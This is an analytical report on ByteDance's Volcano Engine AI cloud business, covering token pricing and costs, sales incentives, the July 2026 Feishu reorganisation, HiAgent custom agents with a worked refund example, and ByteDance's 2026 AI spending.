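Volcano Engine passes some of the saving from caching on to customers. Its documentation page *doubao-1.5-ui-tars* lists separate charges for cached input and for storing it. On the unofficial price list for Doubao 1.8, a million input tokens cost 0.8 yuan when new and 0.16 yuan when the model can reuse them, while storing them costs 0.017 yuan an hour. Reusing a million tokens once therefore saves 0.64 yuan, enough to pay for more than 37 hours of storage. Agents benefit most because they resend much of the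 same material at every step of a task.

Providers can also generate more than one token in each step of the writing stage. In speculative decoding, a fast method guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks all the guesses at once. Alibaba got about 1.9 tokens per step this way in a service that analyses data for merchants.

Keeping machines busy matters just as much, because once a GPU has fetched the model's numbers from memory, it can use them for many customers' answers at the same time. In one arrangement that Alibaba tested for the same merchant service, each GPU produced 233 output tokens a second when the system handled 64 requests at once, 550 with 256 requests and 600 with 512. If a GPU costs the same per hour however busy it is, going from 64 requests to 512 cuts the cost of an output token by 61%. But customers get their answers more slowly, as the time to produce each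 token rises from 16 to 28 milliseconds.

But most of that gain came at smaller loads. Doubling the load from 256 requests to 512 raised output by only 9%. A provider can keep a group of machines this busy with far less traffic than ByteDance has, and once the machines are full, it has to buy more.

ByteDance's size helps more with costs that do not grow with use, such as the salaries of the engineers who improve the software. Tan Dai's example is that making servers one percentage point more productive is worth 100 times as much across a million servers as across 10,000. If these engineers cost 500 million yuan a year, they would add 0.17 yuan to the cost of every million tokens at a volume of 8 trillion tokens a day, roughly what Volcano Engine's outside customers may have been using in early 2026. At the 180 trillion tokens a day that all Doubao models handled by June, they would add less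 than 0.01 yuan. The difference would be a fifth of the 2024 price, but it is trivial compared with the 6 yuan that Volcano Engine now charges for its best language model.

ByteDance's consumer apps may also help keep its machines busy when offices are closed. Tan Dai said in an interview (Cheng, 2026, *Volcano Engine bets better models, not lower prices*) that people had used earlier video models more at weekends, while Seedance 2.0 was more than twice as busy on weekdays. A company that serves both entertainment and work could use the same GPUs all week, leaving fewer idle at weekends than a provider with only business customers.

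### Efficiency or subsidy?

Techniques that everyone uses can explain why AI is cheap in China but not why one provider is cheaper than another. Alibaba has the main techniques, as its paper shows, and has released the software for anyone to use. Cheng accepts that prices converged as the techniques spread, but argues that Volcano Engine can afford those prices more easily because of its volume, while smaller providers that match them may lose money.

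黄青春 (2026) disputes the benefits of size in *字节开始跟你算账了*, arguing that a social network becomes cheaper to run per user as it grows, but every conversation with a model needs GPU time, so heavier use only raises the bill. Alibaba's measurements support a position between the two views. They show that cost per token falls as machines get busier, then falls little further. ByteDance's size probably gives it an advantage over a small start-up, but less of one over Alibaba, which also has huge consumer businesses.

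黄青春 also estimates that computing for Doubao's 180 trillion daily tokens costs 130 million to 240 million yuan a day, which works out at 0.7 to 1.3 yuan per million tokens. If the estimate is right, ByteDance would make little or nothing on tokens sold at the 2024 price of 0.8 yuan per million. The list prices of its newest models are well above that cost, but the estimate averages every kind of use, from reused text, which is very cheap to process, to much more expensive video.

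Revenue figures suggest that Volcano Engine's customers have been paying very little for text. IDC's market shares imply that the company earned about 0.5 billion yuan from language models in the first half of 2026. If it still handled half of all the tokens in the market, and video accounted for a few per cent of the total, its customers paid roughly 0.4 yuan per million language tokens, while other providers' customers paid about 3 yuan. The gap depends heavily on the assumed share of tokens. If Volcano Engine handled only a quarter, its average would be about 0.8 yuan, which still seems to be much less than other providers received. Its customers may have chosen cheaper models, reused more input or negotiated larger discounts.

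This looks like a modest subsidy. Text may cost ByteDance less than 0.4 yuan per million tokens, and Tan Dai insists the company has always wanted "scale with gross margin", meaning growth from sales that bring in more than they cost to supply. ByteDance could also accept a small loss on text because video brings in most of its model revenue.

Selling at a loss would not be unusual. Most Chinese developers are squeezing their profits or losing money to attract programmers and makers of agents, according to *集体涨价，大模型开始找你“要钱”* (江宇, 2026). DeepSeek shows that efficiency can also produce very low prices. 江宇 reports that it reduced the cost of inference by 73% through better algorithms and by adapting its software to Chinese chips, and then made a 75% price cut permanent. Its price for reused input went as low as 0.025 yuan per million tokens, while Volcano Engine charges 1.2 yuan for reused input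 with its best model. Volcano Engine is therefore not the cheapest supplier in China, at least for customers who want a leading model.

### Higher prices for better models

Volcano Engine's list prices for its main language models have risen steeply since early 2026. The February prices come from xairouter's *Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro*, a third-party listing. The June prices come from 心月's *Seedance 2.5将于7月上线,服务具身智能、工业制造等产业场景* (2026), and 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型2.1 Pro发布* (2026) confirms them. The table gives the lowest band where prices depend on length.

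| Launch | Model | Input, yuan per million tokens | Output, yuan per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Doubao Pro | 0.8 | – |
| June 2025 | Doubao 1.6 | 0.8 | 8 |
| February 2026 | Doubao 2.0 Pro | 3.2 | 16 |
| June 2026 | Doubao 2.1 Turbo | 3 | 15 |
| June 2026 | Doubao 2.1 Pro | 6 | 30 |

If each of the furniture retailer's requests uses 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, a million requests would cost 5,600 yuan with Doubao 1.6 and 27,000 yuan with Doubao 2.1 Pro. The newer model can do harder work, such as writing software for hours without help, but the retailer would gain little from that if it only needs to answer questions about sofas.

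These increases seem to conflict with what Volcano Engine said when a shortage of computing power led some competitors to raise prices in 2026. According to Cheng, the company said it would not follow them, because it cared more about expanding use than about short-term profit. Around the time of the June launch, however, Tan Dai said that models had been cheap in 2024 because they "were only worth that much at the time", and that stronger ones could command higher prices.

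Both statements can be true if Volcano Engine keeps its old prices for existing models and charges more for new ones. Customers can also choose Doubao 2.1 Turbo, which costs slightly less than Doubao 2.0 Pro did. But they can't keep old models for ever. LLM Reference's *Volcengine Models*, a third-party catalogue, lists Doubao 1.5 Pro and Doubao 1.8 as retired on 21 September 2026. In November the lowest input price in the catalogue was $0.118 per million tokens, or about 0.8 yuan, for Doubao Lite, one of ByteDance's lightest models. ByteDance had charged about the same for its strongest model in 2024.

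Tan Dai's explanation of the pricing has changed as prices have. In 2024 he stressed falling costs. In 2026 he said that Volcano Engine starts from what the tokens are worth to the customer rather than from a target margin, and that the customer should gain at least two or three times the cost of switching. He gave the example of an advertisement that used to cost 100 yuan per second of film and costs a few yuan per second with Seedance, a saving of more than 90%.

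The company now prefers to compare itself with American developers. It says Doubao 2.1 Pro costs nearly 80% less to use than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but that doesn't show that Doubao is cheaper than the Chinese models Qwen or DeepSeek.

Large customers can also negotiate discounts from list prices. By August 2026 Volcano Engine's salespeople were reportedly giving 20% to 30% off, while Alibaba was more restrained. Even a 30% discount would leave the input price of Doubao 2.1 Pro at 4.2 yuan, above the full price of the model it replaced. But where two providers' list prices are close, such a discount could easily decide who gets the contract.

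## How has ByteDance organised its sales to companies?

Volcano Engine rewards its salespeople more for selling AI models than for selling ordinary cloud services. Since July 2026 it has also run the sales of Feishu, ByteDance's workplace app. The size of its sales force is unknown, and none of the press accounts of the hiring reported by the *Financial Times* gives a headcount, region or industry.

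### Recruitment and pay

Volcano Engine was still recruiting in 2026 and could be selective. Leiphone's *BAT的「AI云销售」，困在MaaS内卷战中*, based on interviews with cloud salespeople under pseudonyms, reports that people were queuing for interviews there in the first half of the year. When a regional manager asked one applicant in the final round why they wanted to join, the applicant mentioned ByteDance's consumer apps and the quality of its models. The manager replied that these weren't reasons, and the interview ended in less than ten minutes.

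Pay was one attraction, since commission on tokens was considerably higher than on cloud products. Cheng says that when Volcano Engine made model services a priority, it made token use a core measure of sales performance and gave model services several times the weight of traditional cloud services of the same value. Cheng does not give the exact multiple. Leiphone describes a harsher rule, under which salespeople fail their assessment if their customers use too few tokens, however much else they sell.

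Suppose the multiple is three, and a salesperson has time for only one of two deals with a furniture retailer. Renting the retailer 1 million yuan of servers would count as 1 million towards the salesperson's target, while selling it 400,000 yuan of model services would count as 1.2 million. The salesperson will offer the models, even though ByteDance would take in 600,000 yuan less. A salesperson who is short of tokens has even less reason to offer the servers.

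ByteDance had a good reason to accept that loss, because the retailer probably rented its servers from Alibaba already but was unlikely to have a regular supplier of models in 2024. Model contracts also start small. According to Leiphone, some salespeople at an unnamed cloud company sold only a few hundred thousand yuan of model services in all of 2025. Without extra credit, few salespeople would have spent much time selling them.

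Counting tokens creates a different problem, because tokens vary in price. At the list prices of mid-to-late 2026, 100,000 yuan would buy about 125 billion input tokens from Doubao Lite, 17 billion from Doubao 2.1 Pro or 4.3 billion video tokens from Seedance 2.0 Mini. A salesperson judged by tokens sold would do best selling the cheapest model and worst selling video, which brings in more than half of Volcano Engine's model revenue. The salesperson would also have no reason to mention the low reasoning setting, which makes answers shorter and cheaper.

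Tan Dai told the Chinese news site 36Kr in June 2026 that token revenue was "definitely" the most important measure for model services, according to Cheng in *Volcano Engine bets better models, not lower prices, will decide the MaaS race*. Measuring revenue removes the bias towards cheap tokens. But Leiphone was still describing the rule on token volume in September, so the company may use both measures.

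A revenue target can also distort sales if one product counts for more than another. Leiphone reports that salespeople at unnamed cloud companies gave model buyers vouchers for ordinary cloud services, which kept model revenue intact and shifted the cost to the cloud services' accounts. Leiphone does not report this at Volcano Engine, but salespeople there have the same incentive because model sales count for more.

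### Lee's objection and Feishu's record

Edison Lee, the Jefferies analyst, thought ByteDance lacked corporate experience and industry knowledge, and objected that higher commission wouldn't give salespeople an understanding of how an insurer or a steelmaker works. Lee accepted that ByteDance was growing, and said it was taking market share from Tencent and Huawei, according to Gülen.

Experience matters because large companies are slow and particular buyers. One salesperson told Leiphone that it took three months just to get their employer onto an insurance company's list of approved suppliers. Specialists then have to work out which tasks the model should do, adapt the product and get it running. A supplier that has already done this for several insurers has a clear advantage in selling to another.

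Feishu is the main evidence for Lee's view. ByteDance began developing it in 2016 and released it to other companies in 2019, but it was still not a large business when the *Financial Times* article was published. Caixin's *In Depth* (2026) reports that Feishu had a surge of new users in 2026 because it was the only Chinese messaging platform that worked with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that became hugely popular early that year. According to the headline of Caixin's *飞书上半年ARR增速创新高 字节跳动加大投资企业市场* (2026), Feishu's annualised revenue grew at a record rate in the first half of the year.

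According to DoNews' *字节跳动To B战略升级*, more than 90% of Feishu's new customers in the second quarter also bought its AI products. This is good evidence that new customers want AI, but the percentage doesn't show how many new customers there were.

Lee's objection may matter less for models than for older cloud services. When providers' servers were much alike, a salesperson could win a contract with dinners, gifts and a good price. Salespeople told Leiphone that this no longer works, because customers first ask which model is best at the job. After ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 in February 2026, some customers offered to pay 3 million yuan in advance for access, and hardly anyone got a discount. But few products are so far ahead of their rivals, and a bank choosing between two language models of similar quality has more reason to care which supplier understands banking.

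### Engineers and film directors

Tan seems to accept part of the criticism. According to Cheng, Tan said in the June interview with 36Kr that companies that did not start out as digital businesses often don't know how to use AI, and that Volcano Engine has to work alongside and advise them. China's business software industry is too weak to do much of this work for Volcano Engine.

Volcano Engine has a team of what Tan calls "frontier deployment engineers", who work with different industries. Other software companies usually call them forward-deployed engineers, who work closely with a customer to fit a product to its needs. At Volcano Engine, they build what programmers call a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, stored material and a set way of working. Film studios, for example, often have no proper catalogue of their digital material, so a video model can't make good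 use of it.

Tan was also trying to recruit film directors, because programmers don't know how a film gets made. A director who was already a customer had suggested one of Seedance's newer features, which generates a finished shot from a blockout. Science-fiction crews often start with a blockout, a rough three-dimensional layout showing where the characters stand and how the action unfolds.

This is a sensible way to acquire expertise, but ByteDance has started with an industry it already knew well. It runs Douyin and CapCut, which millions of people use to make videos. Lee's doubts apply more to banks, hospitals and factories, and Tan did not say how many engineers were working with those.

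### The reorganisation of July 2026

On 30 July 2026 ByteDance broke up Feishu, which had been a separate business. According to Caixin, Feishu had been one of six main units whose heads reported directly to the chief executive, Liang Rubo. 钛媒体's *字节调整飞书、火山、豆包组织架构，ToB业务走向一体化* (2026) calls the change the largest to ByteDance's corporate business since 2021.

Feishu's product team joined the team behind the Doubao chatbot, led by Zhao Qi. Xie Xin, who had run Feishu, now reports to Zhao. Feishu's sales and service staff joined Volcano Engine's in the Creativity Service Platform, and Feishu's heads of sales and marketing now report to Tan. ByteDance already split the work this way for Trae, a programming tool, and Coze, a tool for building agents. The Doubao side developed their corporate versions, and Volcano Engine sold them.

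ByteDance wanted "stronger AI product competitiveness and customer service capabilities", according to The Next Web's *ByteDance quietly makes $4bn a year from AI* (2026). Before large models, 钛媒体 explains, Feishu and Volcano Engine shared many customers and could pass leads to each other, but their products did not depend on each other. Agents changed that because they use both. If a manager asks an agent to prepare for a client meeting, it needs a model and computing power, which Volcano Engine supplies. It also needs the client's messages, notes from the last meeting and a record of which files the manager may see, and a company that uses Feishu keeps these there.

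The first major product to follow was Doubao Work, which ByteDance launched on 25 August. Caixin's *ByteDance Consolidates AI Office Tools Around Doubao* (2026) describes it as a combination of workplace agents and Feishu. Employees give it tasks, and it shares their Feishu accounts and can use the information in them. One salesperson can now offer a company the agent, the workplace app and the computing they run on.

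In a rare public appearance at a Feishu event on 15 September, Liang said that ByteDance would put more resources into the corporate market. According to Yicai Global's *China’s ByteDance to Invest More in Enterprise Market as AI Agents Mature*, Liang argued that once agents are good enough to use, they have to be closely integrated with models and collaboration software. Yicai Global reports no budget or hiring target, but the promise fits Liang's statement to Volcano Engine's customers in June that model services were becoming one of ByteDance's basic businesses.

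### Alibaba Cloud and DingTalk

Alibaba tried something similar in 2020 and gave up three years later. 徐晓飞 (2026), in *从飞书火山整合，看阿里「云钉一体」踩过的坑*, describes the attempt, relying partly on the recollections of pseudonymous former employees.

Alibaba Cloud had been selling large systems to governments and big companies, but it had few applications to run on them. Around 2018 one district government paid nearly 100 million yuan for a data platform and then put almost no software on it. DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace app, had applications and a great many small-business customers. Hu Xiaoming, then head of Alibaba Cloud, wanted to bring the two businesses together, but DingTalk's head refused.

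Zhang Jianfeng, who replaced Hu in November 2018, wanted DingTalk to bring customers to Alibaba's cloud, as Office does for Microsoft's. Alibaba announced the merger of the two in September 2020, but its leaders had never agreed on DingTalk's purpose. Daniel Zhang, the group's chief executive, wanted it to raise the sales of every Alibaba business, while DingTalk's head had wanted to run it as an independent consumer-style product and make hardware.

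The first difficulty was that DingTalk brought little business to the cloud. Most Chinese cloud spending went on rented machines, and messages and calendars don't need many. Meanwhile, Alibaba Cloud's growth was slowing, eventually to single-digit percentages, and it had set itself a revenue target of 100 billion yuan. Its managers went back to the large custom projects that Zhang Jianfeng had wanted to leave behind. Systems installed privately for a single customer rose from about 30% of its revenue in 2018 to half in 2021.

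The sales teams also got in each other's way. Alibaba Cloud found the customers and signed the contracts, while DingTalk's staff handled the stages in between. DingTalk had designed its product and trained its staff for small businesses, but its salespeople now had to visit some of the largest companies in China. It hurriedly set up departments to serve these companies, but the departments were not ready, and DingTalk lost some of the large customers it was pursuing. Alibaba announced in August 2023 that it would separate the two businesses.

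ByteDance has a better case for its merger on the first point. A workplace app can now bring a cloud provider substantial revenue, because an agent uses tokens whenever it reads a document or plans a step. An employee's agent that used a million tokens a day on Doubao 2.1 Pro would bring in about 1,500 yuan over 250 working days, even if every token were charged at the lower input price. 钛媒体 reports that some in the industry think Alibaba's merger came too early for this reason. Alibaba is now making similar plans.

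The comparison holds better for sales. Feishu's staff are used to selling office software and Volcano Engine's to selling models and computing, and customers install and use these products quite differently. 徐晓飞 sees two main tests for ByteDance: whether it can merge these two teams, and whether its leaders and Volcano Engine's will continue to agree on the purpose of the merger. Liang's speech in September suggests that they agreed at the start, but Alibaba's merger failed only after three years.

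Unlike Alibaba, ByteDance also separated product development from sales. Feishu's developers may therefore feel less pressure to meet sales targets than Alibaba Cloud's did. But when a large customer asks for a change to Feishu, Tan's salespeople have to persuade Zhao's developers to make it.

Volcano Engine raised its revenue target during 2026, so it could be tempted, as Alibaba Cloud was, to chase large custom projects. Its rule on tokens should provide some protection, because a system that runs on a customer's own machines presumably adds nothing to the salesperson's token count, however much the customer pays. But banks and government offices often insist on such systems, so the rule also discourages salespeople from pursuing the customers with whom ByteDance most needs experience.

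## What are the custom AI agents, and what do ByteDance's data and models add?

Companies build custom agents on Volcano Engine's HiAgent platform using their own documents, software and rules. ByteDance supplies the tools and often the model. Experience with its consumer apps has probably improved both, but a company that buys an agent doesn't appear to get any of ByteDance's user data. In June 2026 Volcano Engine rated its best language model roughly equal to two of Anthropic's Claude models.

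### What HiAgent contains

Volcano Engine launched HiAgent in 2024 for companies that wanted agents but had few people who could program them. An agent built on HiAgent has a model and up to four other parts. The prompt is a set of written instructions about the agent's job and limits. A knowledge base holds the company's documents in a form the agent can search. Plug-ins connect the agent to other software, such as a stock database or a personnel system. A workflow fixes the order of steps where the company doesn't want the model to choose it. Staff can assemble these parts on screen with little or no code, or start from a template for a common job such as customer service. Programmers can use Volcano Engine's developer kit, *HiAgent-SDK*, which has separate services for chat, knowledge bases and tools.

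Customers can install HiAgent on their own machines, which matters to banks and state-owned companies. It comes with Doubao but also accepts other developers' models, closed or open-weight, and models that the customer has trained. Employees can use the finished agent in Feishu, in the rival workplace apps DingTalk and WeCom, or in the company's own software. Alibaba Cloud's *Agent management* lists HiAgent among the platforms whose agents work with Quick BI, Alibaba's tool for analysing business data.

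*Volcano Engine Leads AI Agent Boom* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that HiAgent has expanded to cover the whole life of an agent, from planning to monitoring and improvement. One module collects data from agents at work so that developers can improve them, and a portal helps employees find the right agent among hundreds. In December 2025, Volcano Engine announced an addition to HiAgent called HiAgent Workbench and another agent platform, AgentKit, according to Pandaily's *Volcano Engine Releases Doubao Large Model 1.8*.

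The customer still has to supply most of what makes an agent useful. *AI赋能交晓智平台* (2025), a training course by Xi'an Jiaotong University, shows the work involved. The university's own agent platform offers Doubao among other models and a web-search plug-in from Volcano Engine, though the course doesn't name HiAgent. In the course's example, a battery researcher wants to ask questions about a table of more than ten thousand measurements without writing code. The researcher uploads the table, explains each column's meaning and unit, chooses a model, writes the prompt and adds a plug-in for charts, because the language model can't draw them.

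Even then, the model could misread a simple question about the largest charging capacity. The course's remedy was to tell the model in the prompt to multiply the average charging current by the longest time step. Writing that instruction required knowledge of batteries. An insurer would similarly have to explain what it counts as a claim, and a retailer what it counts as a return.

Zhang Xin, a vice-president of Volcano Engine, told zhangxinyue that "it's incredibly difficult to create general-purpose Agents". Templates save some work, but each agent still needs adapting to its task and regular adjustment afterwards. For one carmaker's in-car assistant, Volcano Engine's specialists helped write test questions and prompts, prepare training examples and adjust the model.

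This makes custom agents a different business from selling tokens. Chinese organisations awarded 570 contracts for agent platforms in 2024, with a disclosed value of 2.35 billion yuan, zhangxinyue reports. That averages at least 4.1 million yuan per contract with a disclosed value, far more than some cloud salespeople sold in model services in all of 2025. Volcano Engine had won the most contracts, by number and by value, since the second half of 2024.

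Demand was less steady than zhangxinyue's account suggests. Buyers awarded 371 contracts in the first half of 2025, 3.5 times as many as a year earlier. That implies about 106 in the first half of 2024 and 464 in the second, so the number fell by a fifth between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. Buyers may award more contracts late in the year, but the 3.5-fold increase exaggerates the growth.

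### An agent handles a refund

Suppose the furniture retailer from the earlier examples builds an agent on HiAgent to handle damaged deliveries. A customer-service worker tells the agent in Feishu that a customer's 6,000-yuan sofa arrived with a broken leg, and asks it to arrange a refund.

The agent first has to identify the user. The worker may read the returns policy and customers' orders but not supplier contracts or colleagues' salaries. The retailer has to apply these limits before any text reaches the model, because a model given a confidential contract may repeat part of it. Volcano Engine's white paper on AI security, *生成式AI安全白皮书* (2025), advises companies to manage models, data, access rights and compliance checks as one system. Volcano Engine's manual for Data Agent, a related product that analyses company data and connects to HiAgent, covers permissions for each user and each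 resource.

Next, the agent looks for the rule on damaged goods. When the retailer added its policy to the knowledge base, the software cut the policy into short passages. The agent retrieves the passages closest in meaning to the request, so it can find the rule even if the worker writes "broken leg" where the policy says "structural damage". It then gives those passages to the model. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

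An old document can still lead to a wrong answer. In the version of Data Agent that customers install themselves, a developer can add Feishu documents or local files as knowledge and set them to update daily, according to Volcano Engine's developer instructions. Without that setting, the software doesn't update them. If the retailer shortened its returns period at noon, an agent set up the same way might apply the old rule until the next day, or indefinitely if daily updates were off.

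The agent looks up the order itself in a database. The model turns the worker's request into a database query, which returns the exact price and delivery date. The Xi'an course recommends this method for tables because searching passages of text can produce factual errors and imprecise calculations. However, database queries work poorly for vaguely worded questions. According to the course, answers also became more accurate when staff described the columns more precisely.

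The agent now has the delivery date, which was four days ago, and the policy, which allows a full refund. It uses a plug-in to prepare the payment, but the retailer's workflow requires a manager to approve any refund above 1,000 yuan. The manager receives the order, the customer's photograph and the relevant passage of the policy, and the plug-in sends the money after the manager approves the payment. The retailer should put this limit in the workflow and not just in the prompt, because the payment software can then block an unapproved refund even if the model fails to follow the prompt.

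The platform records each step, and the retailer should make sure the record includes the manager's name. The Xi'an platform, for instance, shows how long each step took and lets staff open the step's input and output. If the customer later complains that the refund was too small, the retailer can see whether the agent found the wrong policy, the database held the wrong price or the manager approved the wrong amount.

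If the agent calls Doubao 2.1 Pro five times, with an average of 6,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens per call, processing the refund costs about 0.23 yuan, compared with less than 0.03 yuan for a single short answer. Caching would reduce the difference. The Xi'an platform normally limits an agent to five rounds, with a maximum of fifteen, so an agent that gets stuck can't run indefinitely.

### ArkClaw and individual experiments

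The refund agent suits a company that already knows how it handles refunds. Employees who are still looking for uses of AI need something quicker to set up, and Volcano Engine sells them ArkClaw, a hosted version of the open-source agent OpenClaw. Ordinary users can start without installing OpenClaw or maintaining a computer for it. CnTechPost's *ByteDance joins OpenClaw race with launch of cloud-based ArkClaw* (2026) reports that Volcano Engine launched ArkClaw on 9 March 2026, after Tencent and Alibaba released similar products.

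ArkClaw leaves more of the planning to the model. A buyer at the furniture retailer might ask it every Monday to compare the prices in suppliers' emails, and change the request each week until the result is useful. The company could then rebuild the process in HiAgent with fixed steps, proper permissions and a log. Cheng reports that Volcano Engine intends customers to try out ideas in the personal edition of ArkClaw, which it calls an "agile-state agent", and then use HiAgent to turn the successful ones into settled processes.

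The products partly overlap. Claw Times, citing the *South China Morning Post*, describes ArkClaw as a managed service for companies and says it also runs agents and directs their requests to models. ArkClaw's chief architect, Li Guodong, compared it to cloud services for MySQL, a free database that many companies pay a cloud provider to run for them. Volcano Engine has also released OpenViking, an open-source database that gives agents long-term memory.

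Such services can earn money even though the underlying program is free, because an agent needs a model and somewhere to run. But OpenClaw doesn't tie its users to ByteDance. Alibaba Cloud's *OpenClaw* gives the commands for connecting it to Qwen models, so users who install the program themselves can switch suppliers fairly easily.

### What ByteDance's data adds

According to Saifutdinova, the newspaper's sources said that ByteDance's products for companies draw on its extensive data sets. This could mean that ByteDance trains its models on data from its apps, that it learns from running those apps, or that its customers' agents can look things up in its data. The evidence for each possibility is very different.

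ByteDance has an obvious reason to train on its own data, because Douyin holds an enormous collection of videos. Tan Dai told Cheng that developers can improve video generation on a massive scale with unsupervised methods, in which a model learns from material that people haven't labelled. A company with more video would have more material for training. But Tan credited Seedance 2.0's success to the strength of ByteDance's language and image models and to China's active video makers, and did not say how much of the training material came from Douyin. The advantage is plausible for video but less obvious for an agent that reviews contracts, because short videos contain little contract text.

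There is better evidence that ByteDance learns from running AI in its own products. Cheng says the Doubao chatbot, Dreamina, Douyin, Feishu and dozens of other businesses use Volcano Engine's models and report problems. The Seed team, which develops the models, uses these reports to improve them, and Volcano Engine's agent team uses the reports to improve its tools. If an agent in the Doubao app often fails because it misreads a web page, for example, engineers can correct the fault for corporate customers as well.

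ByteDance's own apps account for most of its token use, so it probably sees many faults before its customers do, but Cheng doesn't measure how much this has improved HiAgent. Ordinary chat is also of limited help in building agents, and Li said that agents still accounted for a single-digit percentage of token use. If Li meant a percentage of all the 100 trillion tokens a day that ByteDance was reportedly handling in March 2026, even 1% would be a trillion a day. That is plenty of material, but much of it must come from personal tasks that are quite unlike an insurer's claims process.

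Most of the data that a client's agent can look up is the client's own. The manual for Volcano Ark, Volcano Engine's model service, describes one tool for searching a customer's private knowledge base and another for searching the web. Volcano Engine's content team also supplies the web-search plug-in on the Xi'an platform. The other plug-ins that the university lists do things like read PDFs, draw charts and send messages. None of them gives access to Douyin users' records, so a shop is unlikely to learn from an agent what its customers watch on Douyin.

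Clients may worry more about data going the other way, to ByteDance. The February 2025 version of Volcano Engine's data protection agreement sets out customers' obligations for handling and securing personal information and their own data. It overrides conflicting data terms in other agreements about Volcano Engine's products unless the two sides have signed a separate special agreement. A promise in an ordinary sales contract about using a client's documents for training would therefore not apply if it conflicted with the data protection agreement. A bank that wants stricter limits should put them in a special agreement.

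If the bank installs HiAgent on its own machines, its documents stay there, but an agent that uses a model in ByteDance's cloud still sends the relevant passages to that model with every request. To keep everything in-house, the bank has to install the model as well, and it may then have to do without ByteDance's best models.

### Closed and open-weight models

ByteDance has a fairly clear commercial reason for selling some of its best models only through Volcano Engine. If ByteDance published Doubao 2.1 Pro, Alibaba could run it on its own GPUs and charge less than ByteDance does, because Alibaba would have no training costs to recover. Customers could also run the model themselves and pay ByteDance nothing. Keeping it closed means everyone who wants it has to become a Volcano Engine customer.

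ByteDance shares the software around its models more freely. In 2025 it published the core of its agent-building tool Coze, including Coze Studio, which lets developers assemble agents visually. According to zhangxinyue (2025), more than 10,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had marked Coze Studio as a favourite within three days. ByteDance gives up little revenue by releasing these tools for free, and it gains if some agents built with them use paid Doubao tokens.

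Volcano Engine also sells access to competitors' models. One of its subscriptions includes DeepSeek V4, Zhipu's GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7, according to BestHub's *ByteDance’s Agent Plan Enhances Hermes Agent and Claude Code*. Other clouds can offer open-weight models too, so leaving them out would send customers elsewhere. When a customer picks DeepSeek, Volcano Engine still sells the computing without having paid to train the model. The subscription's automatic mode chooses a model based on the task's difficulty and the speed required, which gives Volcano Engine some influence over how often customers use Doubao.

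A customer using a closed model doesn't need GPUs or engineers to run it and can switch to a new version as soon as one appears, but can't keep using an old one after the provider retires it. Doubao 1.8 was available for only about nine months, so a company that spent two months testing an agent on it would have had about seven months of use before needing a replacement.

With an open-weight model, the retailer could keep the same version for years, install it on its own machines or move it to another cloud. It would also keep any improvements from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on the company's own examples. Volcano Ark also offers fine-tuning, but a customer that fine-tunes a closed Doubao model can presumably use the result only on Volcano Ark. To run an open-weight model independently, the retailer would have to pay for the machines and staff, or find another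 provider to run it.

A customer that changes models may still be tied to the platform. The Xi'an platform lets staff switch between models with one click, and the course recommends GLM-4-Plus or Qwen-Max over Doubao for its battery example. Prompts, workflows and stored memory are harder to move. Zhang Xin argues that agents create loyalty because they accumulate knowledge, and that without portable data "migrating platforms becomes impractical". This benefits Volcano Engine, so a careful customer would keep copies of its documents, prompts and test questions outside HiAgent from the start.

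Alibaba has moved closer to ByteDance's approach. Saifutdinova reports that by January 2026 it had kept some of its leading Qwen models closed for several months, although it remained one of the strongest supporters of open models in China. It can still attract developers with free models while charging for the strongest ones. A customer that wants either company's best model may therefore have to use a closed one, but Alibaba offers more open alternatives.

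### How capable are the models?

An agent needs a more reliable model than a chatbot does, because its mistakes accumulate. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and every mistake ruins the task, it will complete 90% of five-step tasks but only 67% of twenty-step tasks. Coding ability matters even to companies that don't write software, because agents often work by writing small programs or using other software. For most of the time Volcano Engine was gaining customers, coding was a gap in ByteDance's range of models.

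ByteDance tried to fill it with Doubao 2.1 Pro (Doubao-Seed-2.1 Pro), which it launched on 23 June 2026. According to Volcano Engine, the model did about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 on Terminal-Bench, which tests whether an AI can complete programming tasks by typing commands into a computer. Tan told Cheng that Doubao matched the general level of the older Claude Opus 4.6, could surpass it in coding, and had "truly earned a seat at the table".

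Volcano Engine had a reason to choose favourable tests, and a programming score is only a rough guide to how a model will handle refunds. Results also depend on the software around the model. The retailer would learn more by giving Doubao and Qwen the same 200 old refund cases, with the same documents and plug-ins, and counting how many each resolved correctly. Anthropic has released newer models since June, so the comparison doesn't show how Doubao ranked at the end of the year.

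Tan proposed a developer's recurring revenue as a harder test than benchmarks. If a Chinese model has really caught up in coding, Tan said, "people will pay you". By that standard ByteDance had some way to go, since it ranked only third in China for language-model revenue in the first half of 2026. But Doubao 2.1 Pro was on sale for just over a week of that period, so the ranking mostly reflects earlier, weaker models, and sales in the second half will be a fairer test.

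ByteDance no longer makes a separate coding model. It has built coding into the main Doubao series and added Doubao-Seed-Evolving, a version of 2.1 that it planned to update every one or two weeks. If it kept to that schedule, it had released at least eleven updates by early December. Tan recommends this version to customers who always want the latest model, and the fixed version to those who want predictable behavior. A person experimenting with ArkClaw may welcome the improvements. A retailer that has tested its refund agent on 200 cases would do better with the fixed version, since any update could change how the agent applies the rules.

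## What does the push cost ByteDance, and what does it earn?

In late 2025, ByteDance planned to spend about 160 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in 2026, and by May it was discussing spending as much as $70 billion, or roughly 470 billion yuan. IDC estimated Volcano Engine's 2025 AI cloud revenue at about 10 billion yuan. ByteDance's own apps use most of the computing and their profits cover much of the cost, which makes the gap between spending and cloud revenue less alarming.

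### Spending plans for 2026

The 160 billion yuan figure was preliminary. The Standard's *ByteDance plans to spend 160 b yuan towards AI infrastructure in 2026*, citing the *Financial Times*, puts the amount for AI processors at 85 billion yuan. It also gives a price of about $20,000 for Nvidia's powerful H200 chip. At that price, 85 billion yuan would buy about 600,000 chips.

Two people cited in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) said on 9 May that the planned spending had grown by at least 40 billion yuan, to more than 200 billion. One of them attributed the increase to rising memory-chip prices and ByteDance's growing commitment to AI. Some of the extra money would therefore cover higher prices rather than add computing capacity.

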